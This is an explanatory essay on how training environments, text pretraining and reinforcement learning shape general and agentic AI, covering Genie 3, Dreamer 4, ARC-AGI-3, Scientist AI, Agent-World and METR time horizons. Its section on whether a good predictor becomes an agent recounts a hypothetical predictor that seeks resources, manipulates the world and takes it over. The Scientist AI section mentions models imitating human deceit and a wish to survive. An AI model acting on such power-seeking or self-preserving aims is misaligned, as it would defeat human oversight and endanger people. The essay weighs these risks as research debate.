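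TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, a report on a Google talk to game developers, describes worlds that stay consistent for around a minute before the images become chaotic. An agent in such a world has little reason to plan further ahead, because a shelter or a store of food is useless if it disappears. By supplying endless new scenes, a generator can make an environment more open-ended while rewarding long-term strategy less than a conventional simulator would.

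Genie 3 also limits actions to camera movements and one general-purpose "interact" button, according to Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They add that generators of this kind still struggle with the precise physics of objects.

Generated worlds also lack a reliable way to calculate reward. XLand could check whether a purple sphere was near a black cube because it stored the position of both. A generated world consists of images, so something has to judge from them whether the agent succeeded.

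The SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 inside Genie 3, with Gemini as the judge. The agent practised in generated cities on tasks such as looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in generated natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The result is promising, but the tasks mainly involved finding things and walking to them.

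It is also unclear how different the worlds were. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes environment scaling, which requires new rules, from adding new goals or starting points under the same rules. If walking works the same way in every city and forest, a thousand generated places may offer less variety than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues expect learned generators to cover a broader range of worlds than coded ones, but note that their validity needs extra checks.

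### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues built a narrower generator that models Minecraft much more accurately, and trained an agent called Dreamer 4 entirely inside it. They began with about 2,500 hours of people playing the game, including a record of every key press and mouse movement. The training then had three stages:

1. A network learned to predict the next frames from earlier frames and the player's actions.
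2. The network learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks, and to predict when each task would earn its reward.
3. The agent practised with RL inside the network's predictions. It chose actions, and the network generated what would follow and predicted the reward. A penalty discouraged it from straying too far from the behaviour it had imitated.

Dreamer 4 played the real Minecraft only when it was tested. In 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It obtained diamonds in 0.7% of episodes. That rate is low, but no earlier agent had obtained diamonds without practising in the game, and the task takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Practice in the generated world helped most with the hardest steps, and what the agent learned there clearly carried over to the real game.

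Dreamer 4 is less informative about long-term strategy. Its discount factor is 0.997 per frame, and the game runs at 20 frames per second, so a reward one minute away is worth

$$0.997^{1200}\approx 0.027$$

or under 3% of an immediate one. A diamond 20 minutes away is worth practically nothing. The researchers got round this by giving the agent a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks leading up to the diamond, so the long-range plan was theirs.

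A person playing inside Dreamer 4's generator could also complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the best earlier Minecraft generator, the player completed only five, partly because large structures would appear after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's generator uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change into other things.

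Another experiment tested transfer in the generator itself. Its training data included videos from all three of Minecraft's dimensions, but the players' actions only for the ordinary one, the Overworld. In the other two, its prediction accuracy still improved 76% to 80% as much as it would have with actions from all three, so it could apply controls learned in the Overworld to dimensions for which it had only video. But it predicted the Nether, one of those two dimensions, poorly when its training included no video of it.

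Results for robots are more preliminary. Hafner and colleagues trained the generator on recordings of a robot arm, and people could then steer the arm in generated video to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. This shows that the generator can predict plausible videos, but neither Dreamer 4 nor SIMA 2 was tested to see whether an agent trained on such predictions could control a physical arm. The SIMA Team describes robotics as an eventual application.

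### Finishing Minecraft by writing code

In October 2026 a group at Google DeepMind reported that four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, had finished Minecraft by killing its last boss, the Ender Dragon. Their only game-specific tool was Mineflayer, an existing library that lets programs control a player, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*. The run took about 27 hours.

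According to Infobae's *Gemini de Google logra terminar Minecraft después de 27 horas* (2026), each agent played by writing a short program, reading a report of what had happened, and writing another. The agents did not look at the screen or press keys. They divided up the work without being told to and shared notes about mistakes. They died 605 times. For hours they could not kill the dragon, because crystals on tall pillars kept healing it. Then one agent discovered that it could stack dirt, climb to a crystal and smash it by hand. The team destroyed all ten crystals that way, and the dragon died soon afterwards.

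The agents adapted in context for much longer than AdA's half hour, and they had to keep gathering what they needed for later steps. But this was a single documented run on easy difficulty, and Mineflayer supplies structured information that human players don't get, as CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana* points out. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model can see and move in a 3D world. Minecraft is also familiar to a model trained on the internet, where people have written about it extensively.

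### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, tries to remove that advantage. Its small games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to the revised version of the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the code around a language model that builds the prompts, keeps track of what has happened and passes the model's choices to the environment, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*. GPT-6 Astra got the lower score with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats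 models from every company alike. It got the higher score with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time.

The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. The higher one shows what Astra can do with better support. The gap between them suggests that much of its trouble on the Standard harness came from handling a long record of play. People also remember what they have tried, so it doesn't seem unfair to give a model some help with this. By either figure, an agent can now work out the rules of many small worlds it hasn't seen before, which almost no model could do in March. The games don't test whether it could do the same in a large 3D world or over weeks.

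### Agents that could read first

SIMA 2, the Gemini 4 agents and Astra all began as language models, so their success is poor evidence that an open-ended 3D environment can produce general intelligence by itself.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a curriculum. It had to explore and complete a series of steps that built on one another, in a different world each time. But every world followed the rules of Minecraft, so the result doesn't show whether what Dreamer 3 learned would transfer to other games.

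Language is not always the better starting point for acting in a particular world, either. Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer 4 with an agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model that handles images and text. The Gemma agent beat one trained from scratch, but made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes, against 29% for Dreamer 4. Part of Dreamer 4's lead came from its extra practice, but even when both agents only imitated people, the one that had first learned to predict Minecraft videos did better.

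Language-based agents have an advantage when the world changes, as SIMA 2 did when it read the on-screen prompts in The Gunk. These agents learn from text before they act in worlds, whereas children spend years moving about and handling things before they can read, and learn to talk among people who are doing things with them. To test Ngo's route fairly, researchers would need to train an agent in many worlds with different rules, without human text or recordings, so that any success on something like ARC-AGI-3 would have to come from its experience in those worlds.

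## Text prediction and breadth without interaction

An agent trained in many worlds without human text would show what acting can teach by itself. Language models come close to the opposite experiment, because they learn from human text without acting at all. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. If $x_i$ is the $i$th token of a document, training reduces

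$$-\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A language model's training loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. People wrote the documents before training began, so the model's predictions don't change which token comes next. The model can't run experiments, explore, or do anything that makes a later problem easier.

Models trained only to predict text still acquire broad skills. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ngo called OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 big steps towards general systems. A user could make up a task and give a couple of examples, and the model would often perform it. Later models are far more capable, but developers also train them with RL after pretraining, so GPT-3 is clearer evidence of what prediction alone can do.

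Some leading researchers had not expected much from text. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind until 2020, told the podcast Manifold that the company did very little language work at the time, and that most of it used language to steer agents in simulators. He thinks this was because DeepMind's leaders believed intelligence required grounded, embodied data, meaning data from a body acting in a world. That is one employee's recollection, but it fits the effort DeepMind put into XLand.

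### What predicting text can teach

Text prediction rewards a model for knowing facts, since a model that knows the capital of Peru will better predict sentences about Peru. It also rewards some reasoning. If a story says that a train leaves at 9:40 and takes 35 minutes, a model that can add will better predict the arrival time.

Text also carries information about the people who wrote it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model can predict people's words better if it infers what they believe and want. He imagines a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, a model has to guess what else someone with this belief would think, even though hardly anyone has written about it.

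Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements by one unnamed author.

Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and an article begins with four statements from A. An author who believes everything would begin that way only one time in 16, so the probability that this author believes only A is

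$$\frac{1}{1+(1/2)^4}=\frac{16}{17}\approx 94\%$$

The next statement therefore has about a 97% chance of coming from A. A model that ignored authorship would put the chance at 50%, and training would move it away from that estimate.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without labeling their authors. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When he started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. The network had learned to represent authors, and it used those representations to generate text.

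He found similar evidence in experiments on real text. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units came to indicate whether the reviewer liked the product, although the network was never given star ratings. The researchers could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews by fixing that unit at a high or low value. Another team found that models given laboratory instructions kept track of which beakers were full. After the researchers edited a model's internal state so that it represented a beaker as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour from it.

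A third team asked a model questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the questions. The model could evidently produce more true answers than it usually did, and was more likely to produce them when they fit what the supposed author would say.

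Andreas stresses that these are narrow parts of what an agent believes and wants, and that the models often failed. A model may also write as a believer in one document and a sceptic in the next, so he doesn't think a language model as a whole has consistent beliefs or intentions. He thinks it models many agents, and that a suitable context can make it act like one of them.

### From memorising to understanding

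Ngo thinks there is no sharp line between memorising patterns and general intelligence, in response to the objection that a large enough model could do all this by memorising. For example, there are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, and only some of these sums appear in any body of text. A network with limited capacity does better if it learns to add the columns and carry, and it can then do sums it has never seen. Ngo expects patterns drawn from the real world to have a similar effect, pushing a model towards abstractions and gradually towards a world model.

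In 2020 he had suggested that predicting text might not require reasoning. By 2021 he had changed his mind, though he admitted that the success of the GPT models was weaker evidence for his new view because he had adopted it afterwards. If he is right, learning to predict text is one of the easy paths to general intelligence that he had thought might be rare, since each new abstraction slightly improves predictions.

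Yudkowsky replied that the continuum could be real and models like GPT could still get stuck partway along it. Earlier kinds of network had learned shallow patterns and then struggled with deeper ones. The continuum is no reason to expect a particular design to reach human depth, and it doesn't show how much text it would need.

### The case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, accept that language models have a generality that earlier RL agents lacked. But they doubt that models can become superhuman in important fields by learning from human data alone.

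One of their reasons is a shortage of material. They think developers have used, or soon will use, most of the text that could still improve a strong model, and existing text doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved yet. Human judgement is also a limit. If an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it, the model can't learn that a strange-looking recipe makes an excellent cake. It could if its reward depended on whether people enjoyed eating the cake.

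They also argue that a model will inherit the mistakes in human thinking. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world. These examples show that human science needed experiments, but not that a model with records of all those experiments needs to run its own, at least until it reaches a question the records can't settle.

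Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long streams of experience, with rewards that measure the effects of their actions. Their best example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It went far beyond its human examples, but few other activities provide as reliable a reward as formal proof, which a computer can check with certainty.

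They also mention the hypothesis that a single reward in a complex environment could be enough to produce broad intelligence, because earning it might require many different skills. This closely resembles the first two claims in Ngo's argument. But they acknowledge that agents trained in simulators never progressed from closed problems to open-ended ones. So far, experience has produced the most striking discoveries, but breadth has come mainly from human data.

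### Pretraining compared with evolution

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in 2025 that pretraining is a rough substitute for evolution and produces something unlike an animal. The comparison weakens the case for learning everything from experience, since animals don't do that either. A foal can walk within hours of birth because it inherits much of the ability.

However, the genome and pretraining pass on very different things. The human genome can pass on rules for wiring a brain, but not a library's worth of knowledge. A foal is likewise born with a drive to stay near its mother but no knowledge of chemistry. Pretraining gives a language model facts, including those of chemistry, as well as methods and styles of argument, but no body, hunger or childhood.

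Pretraining and experience may therefore be more complementary than the disagreement suggests. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to enable a large amount of independent learning. Andreas sees pretraining as a scaffold for interactive training, which would otherwise take far too long. Even children, whose brains are well suited to learning language, need years of constant interaction with adults to learn it.

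### Would a good predictor become an agent?

Pretraining lets developers avoid the pressure towards agency only if a very good predictor doesn't become an agent anyway. Readers of a draft of Ngo's 2020 report argued about this in comments that Ngo published as *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. Ben Garfinkel pointed out that a program can extrapolate the price of solar panels without caring what the price will be. Adam Gleave asked whether an advanced system would need to run small experiments to learn to predict well. Ngo replied that such a system would still be much more like a pure predictor than an agent trying to impose its will on the world.

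Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the future of AI, thought this impression came from picturing harmless human scientists. He imagined using natural selection to evolve an excellent predictor that could also act, for example with limbs. At first, the winners would walk into a pitch-black hole, where nothing happens and every prediction comes true. After enough selection, he expected a system that gathered resources, took over the world and simplified it so that it could keep predicting perfectly. If episodes were too short for a takeover but too long for hiding to be the best strategy, he expected an intermediate system that would still seek resources and manipulate the world to get more data.

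Ngo answered that even if taking over the world would improve a system's predictions, the system would still have to acquire the necessary motives and skills during training, when it couldn't take over. A system that can read the whole internet but not edit it, and that faces no threats, might never learn to use its actuators for anything except scrolling. It might also end up wanting to understand the world rather than predict it, and only the goal of prediction gives it a reason to make the world more predictable.

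Kokotajlo conceded that a system could interact with the world without being much of an agent, but he thought goal-directed behaviour would become more likely as training moved from a fixed collection of text to reading the live web, then editing it, and finally controlling robots. He also doubted that plentiful data would make planning useless, because planning could save computation or help the system avoid disturbing what it was observing. A predictor trained where its answers changed nothing might also behave badly once its answers had large effects.

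Ordinary pretraining is at the safest end of Kokotajlo's range because his argument requires a system that can make its predictions come true, and a model predicting finished documents can't. In another comment, Ngo wrote that training on language, then mathematics, then other kinds of information might select only very weakly for agency. He suspected that making a system agentic is nearly as hard as making it intelligent, so weak selection wouldn't be enough. He also said he would be surprised to see a language model write good code and do good maths before anyone built an agentic AGI. Language models now do both, which suggests that intellectual skill can come earlier than he expected, although RL contributed a good deal to these abilities.

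Andreas's findings point to another way for agency to appear. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting people who are pursuing goals, though not for achieving goals itself. Ngo noted that GPT-3 often gave sensible plans when asked how to master a skill. Writing down a plan that a person might make is different from choosing actions for their effects, but software that carries out the plan narrows the difference. Even if Ngo is right that agency won't arise without selection for it, this may offer limited reassurance, because predicting human writing selects for some of the necessary abilities.

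### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a capable predictor that would have no goals. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system could help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and assist research on more advanced AI.

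They don't think ordinary pretraining is safe enough, because a model that imitates people may also imitate their deceit and their wish to survive. They also worry about predictions that influence events. A forecast that a candidate will win might help her win, so the system could instead predict what would happen if its forecast had no effect.

In July 2026 LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, released a more formal version of the proposal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system trained to approximate

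$$Q(y\mid x)\approx P_0(y\mid x, D_n)$$

Here $Q$ is the system's estimate that statement $y$ is true in context $x$, $P_0$ represents its assumptions before it sees any data, and $D_n$ is the dataset. The formula describes a reasoner that starts with those assumptions and updates them correctly on all the evidence.

The safety argument relies on two features of the training. First, the dataset separates claims from facts. If an engineer writes that a bridge is safe, the dataset records that this engineer said so on a certain date, and the system has to infer whether it is true. The system would therefore model authors, as Andreas's network did, without learning to write as one of them. Second, training depends only on fixed data and prior assumptions, never on what happens after somebody uses an answer. Even if a predictor made the world more predictable, as Kokotajlo's would, training would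 not reward it for doing so.

A separate program decides whether to release each answer. It asks the predictor how likely a specified harm would be with and without the answer, and compares the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the program withholds an answer and 5% if it releases it. The difference is

$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}-\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99}\approx 1.65$$

so a program with a limit of 1 would withhold the answer.

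This check fails if the predictor underestimates the danger. Bengio and his co-authors prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm in this way. The predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards this. If a disaster required 20 independent errors, each with a probability of one in ten, the chance of all 20 would be $10^{-20}$. But errors in a neural network may not be independent, because one faulty concept can affect thousands of answers. The proof also assumes that dangerous combinations are rare among the predictors that training starts from, and the arguments for that assumption are less certain than the mathematics.

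Much of the system also remains to be built. The 2026 work lists requirements for separating claims from facts but gives no finished method. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by insufficient data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions experiments that could test the assumptions and says researchers there are now working on extensions that act.

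The main objection to Scientist AI is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Somebody could ask it how likely each of a thousand plans is to make them rich, carry out the best one, and repeat with the results. The program that does this could be very short, because the predictor supplies nearly all the intelligence. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent such uses. They would put any agency in separate code that people can inspect, with the predictor checking proposed actions for harm. This should make it easier to identify the combined system's goals, but it wouldn't stop a user from removing the checks, and Ngo's point about economic pressure applies here too.

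Scientist AI might also face the limit that Silver and Sutton describe. In 2025 Bengio's group argued that a non-agentic predictor could design useful experiments for people to run. But if the results were used in later training, the system's outputs would affect what its successors learned. Developers would have to prevent this from becoming the kind of feedback that would invalidate the safety argument.

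### Learning from other people's interactions

Pretraining refutes the strongest version of the human analogy, which holds that a learner must pursue its own goals in an open-ended world to become general. GPT-3 acquired some general ability, though less than a person's, without acting on anything during training. It could perform tasks that its users had just invented.

A weaker version of the analogy still holds, in which someone has to interact with the world, but not necessarily the learner. People had to cook bad meals and run ships aground before anyone could write a reliable recipe or chart a coastline. Text records what they learned, and often how they corrected their mistakes. A language model trained on that text benefits from their experience without having to repeat it.

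People also learn most of what they know from their culture. But children act in the world while they absorb that culture, so we can't tell from human development how much each contributes. Language models absorb culture during pretraining without acting in the world, and they still gain a surprising amount of general ability.

Developers could therefore train models with considerable breadth while barely rewarding long-range strategy, contrary to what Ngo's argument about open-ended environments might suggest. But if Silver and Sutton are right that discoveries beyond human knowledge require experience, an AI company that wants such discoveries would have to let its models act and reward them for the results, which would again push the models towards agency.

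## Reinforcement learning in text and tool environments

AI companies already reward language models for the results of their actions, mostly in environments made of text, code and software tools. This is a current version of Ngo's 2020 suggestion that long interactions in language alone might serve the same purpose as a simulated 3D world. A pretrained model acts by writing text that can, for example, make an offer in a negotiation, change a program or update a database. A checker then determines the model's reward. Pretraining gives the model enough knowledge to start such tasks.

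Most of this practice takes place in imitations of real systems. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that practice on real systems is expensive, can endanger people or their private data, and never repeats exactly.

### One training step on a software task

Suppose a calendar program shows every event an hour late after the clocks go forward. The training task consists of the program's files, a user's bug report and tests hidden from the model.

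The model reads the report and writes a command that searches the files for code about time zones. The environment runs the command and returns the matching lines to the model. The model opens a file, changes two lines, runs the program, gets an error message, corrects its change and signals that it has finished. This ends the episode, which would also have ended if the model had run out of turns. The checker runs the hidden tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

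One score means little without something to compare it with. A widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) therefore has the model attempt the same task several times. Each attempt $i$ has a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is about 0.43. The advantage is then about 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failures less likely.

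GRPO doesn't identify which steps in an attempt mattered. If a successful attempt included ten pointless commands, training reinforces those too. Over many tasks, useful steps should appear in successful attempts more often than pointless ones do. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, as in XLand.

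A pass-or-fail result also carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, attempts at the hardest suitable tasks can run to over a million tokens, so RL on these tasks might provide about a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation. A bit about whether the model's own plan worked may be more useful than a bit about the next word in a document, but the gap helps explain why developers don't start with RL.

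### More attempts, more tasks or new rules

Developers can give a model more practice in several ways, which Zhang and colleagues separate according to what changes.

| What developers add | Example |
|---|---|
| Attempts | The model tries to fix the same calendar bug a thousand more times |
| Tasks | The model fixes other bugs, using the same commands and the same kind of tests |
| Environments | The model manages appointments at a clinic, with different tools and a rule that nobody can restore a cancelled appointment |

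They describe an environment by the probability that an agent will observe $o'$ and receive feedback $y$ after taking action $a$, given everything that has happened so far, $h$:

$$K_E(o',y\mid h,a)$$

A new task changes the goal or the starting point but not these probabilities. Rewriting the clinic's software in another programming language doesn't change them either, if everything still responds the same way.

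An agent that always works under the same rules can learn them once and store them in its weights, so it never has to find out how an unfamiliar system works. If the rules change, its old habits may fail, and it has to discover the new rules by acting and seeing what happens. More attempts and more tasks can make an agent very good at its job without testing its ability to discover new rules.

Counting the distinct environments in a collection is hard. Zhang and colleagues count a generated website as a new task, not a new environment, if its only working buttons are those needed for one errand. They also propose measuring how different two environments are by comparing the records of observations, actions and feedback that an agent could produce in each. This measure detects exact duplicates, but it would also count two environments as different if only the patients' names changed, which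 gives the agent nothing new to learn.

Zhang and colleagues accept that adding tasks may be more worthwhile than adding environments for an agent that will only work in one stable setting. They argue for environment scaling as a research direction but don't test it.

### How Agent-World builds its environments

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, describe a largely automatic way of producing environments. They began with thousands of themes taken from descriptions of real software services, documentation for tools, and companies' specifications for new products. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, then did most of the building:

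1. It searched the web for data on each theme and organised the data into a database, which it enlarged over several rounds.
2. It wrote tools for reading and changing the database, along with tests for each tool. The team kept a tool only if it ran and passed more than half of its tests.
3. It wrote tasks that require the tools, and a way to check the answers.

The result was 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

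The team generated tasks in two ways. In the first, a program picks a chain of tools that could plausibly be used in sequence, such as searching for a flight, booking it and adding it to a calendar. The program runs the chain and records the result. The language model then writes a request that would lead to that result but doesn't name the tools. In the second, the language model writes a demanding request, then a program that fulfils it and another that checks answers. The second method allows tasks with loops and conditions, such as "rebook everyone whose connection is now under an hour".

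An agent then tried each task five times, and the team kept the task if at least two runs succeeded. This removes most impossible tasks. But a tool can fail almost half its tests and still be kept, and so can a task with a wrong reference answer if the agent makes the same mistake in two runs.

The team made tasks harder by lengthening the chains of tools and rewriting requests to give fewer hints. The tasks also change as the agent trains. After a period of training, the agent attempts fresh tasks in 100 environments, five from each of 20 categories. Another model reads the records of its failures, ranks the environments where the agent is weakest and writes instructions for new tasks that target those weaknesses. The agent trains on the new tasks, and the cycle can repeat. This automatic curriculum adds tasks and sometimes more data but does not change the tools, so it is mainly what Zhang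 and colleagues call task scaling, although it takes place within a large collection of environments.

Dong and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first imitated 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model from ByteDance, then practised with GRPO on 5,000 tasks. The team tested them on benchmarks that have their own tools, including MCP-Mark, which covers services such as GitHub and Notion, and BFCL V4, a broader test of tool use.

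| Model | MCP-Mark | BFCL V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-8B after Agent-World | 8.9% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.4% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-14B after Agent-World | 13.3% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 High | 53.1% | 62.9% |

The trained models also beat models of similar size that were trained in other teams' generated environments. They did not outperform strong proprietary models on these benchmarks, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract.

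The team also varied the number of training environments. The average score on four groups of test tasks rose from 18.4% with none to 38.5% with all of them, and most of the gain came from the first 500 environments. The original Qwen3-8B also scores 18.4% on those tasks, so the rise seems to include the benefit of imitating a stronger model as well as any benefit from more environments. If the agents with more environments also trained on more tasks, some of the gain may have come from the extra tasks rather than the variety of rules.

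Two rounds of the failure-driven curriculum raised the 14B model's score on MCP-Mark's database tasks from 29.5% to 38.1%. Most of the improvement came from the first round.

### Testing agents under unfamiliar rules

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separated new tasks from new rules more cleanly. The study used five text environments: an online shop (WebShop), a search engine for answering questions (SearchQA), a crafting game based on Minecraft (TextCraft), a household (ALFWorld) and a grid of rooms (BabyAI). It trained the models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B in one environment at a time and tested them in all five.

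The agents had little trouble with new tasks under familiar rules. Training the 7B model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The agents had more trouble with new rules, as the 7B model's gains in percentage points show.

| Training environment | Gain in the same environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA | 14.9 | 5.9 |
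| TextCraft | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI | 21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 7B model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 in the others. The 3B model gained about 51 and 3.3.

Some skills carried over between environments. Training with the search engine raised the 7B model's shopping score by 18 points, because the model learned to search for a few key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training in BabyAI cut the same model's shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the score fell because the model came to rely on the list of valid actions that BabyAI shows at every step. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same training raised the 3B model's shopping score from 15.3 to 28.4.

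When the team trained models in five environments one after another, the models kept most of what they had learned earlier and ended up performing about as well as models trained on a mixture of the environments. A developer can therefore make a model competent in many settings by training it in each of them. Such a model may still handle unfamiliar settings poorly, even though its range of skills may look like general intelligence.

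Training in one or two environments does little to teach an agent how to learn new rules, so these results don't show what hundreds of environments would do. Agent-World comes closer to testing that, and its models improved on unfamiliar benchmarks. But in all its environments, an agent calls tools that read and change a database, and several of the benchmarks have a similar design. Xi and colleagues changed the rules more drastically and found much less transfer. Both teams used small models, and larger ones may transfer more.

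### Playing games against itself

Transfer from games to academic problems would be more surprising. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had language models play three games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation over resources. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1. None of the games contained mathematics or science questions.

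Because the same model plays both sides, its opponent improves whenever it does. Its win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed between 50% and 53%. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5% of them, but its reasoning improved less than the self-play model's. Liu and colleagues think it learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

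Moving first is an advantage in games like tic-tac-toe, so the team subtracted the average result for each seat, first or second, from that player's reward. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth 1 becomes 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and just gave a move.

Training Qwen3-4B-Base on all three games raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the games taught the model habits of thought that also help in mathematics. Late in training, for example, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions.

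Other results suggest that the games mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average to 39.7%, over half of the full gain. Models already trained further after pretraining improved much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason through RL, gained 1.4. Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, so the other two games added only about one point.

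In the team's tests on unfamiliar games, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at a dice game only 0.2% of the time before training. After training on any one of the three games, even tic-tac-toe, it won at least 97% of the time. The ordinary instruction-following version of the model won 97.6% of the time without any of this training. Tic-tac-toe teaches nothing about dice, so much of this improvement, too, probably came from learning to follow the rules of a game and reply in the right form.

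### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by how long the tasks they can complete take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released in August 2025). METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

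A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and it doesn't necessarily work alone for 16 hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software and machine-learning engineering, so the results are weaker evidence about work whose success is harder to judge.

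Better training environments don't account for all of this growth. The horizon was already rising between 2019 and 2023, when developers improved language models mainly by pretraining them at larger scale. Since then, developers have also used more computation for pretraining and RL, let models reason longer before acting, and improved the harnesses around them.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) argued that AI does well on some very long tasks largely because they are easy to break up and delegate. If people who know little about the whole project could each do a small part, a model can do the same without having learned to pursue one plan for months.

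### Whether better environments will speed up progress

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues against expecting a sudden leap when AI companies replace their crude environments with good ones. He thinks better environments drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the trend already includes them. A steady trend is the sum of many advances that each feel enormous to the people working on them, and progress would slow without new ones. Companies that put more effort into environments must also take it from other work that was probably almost as valuable.

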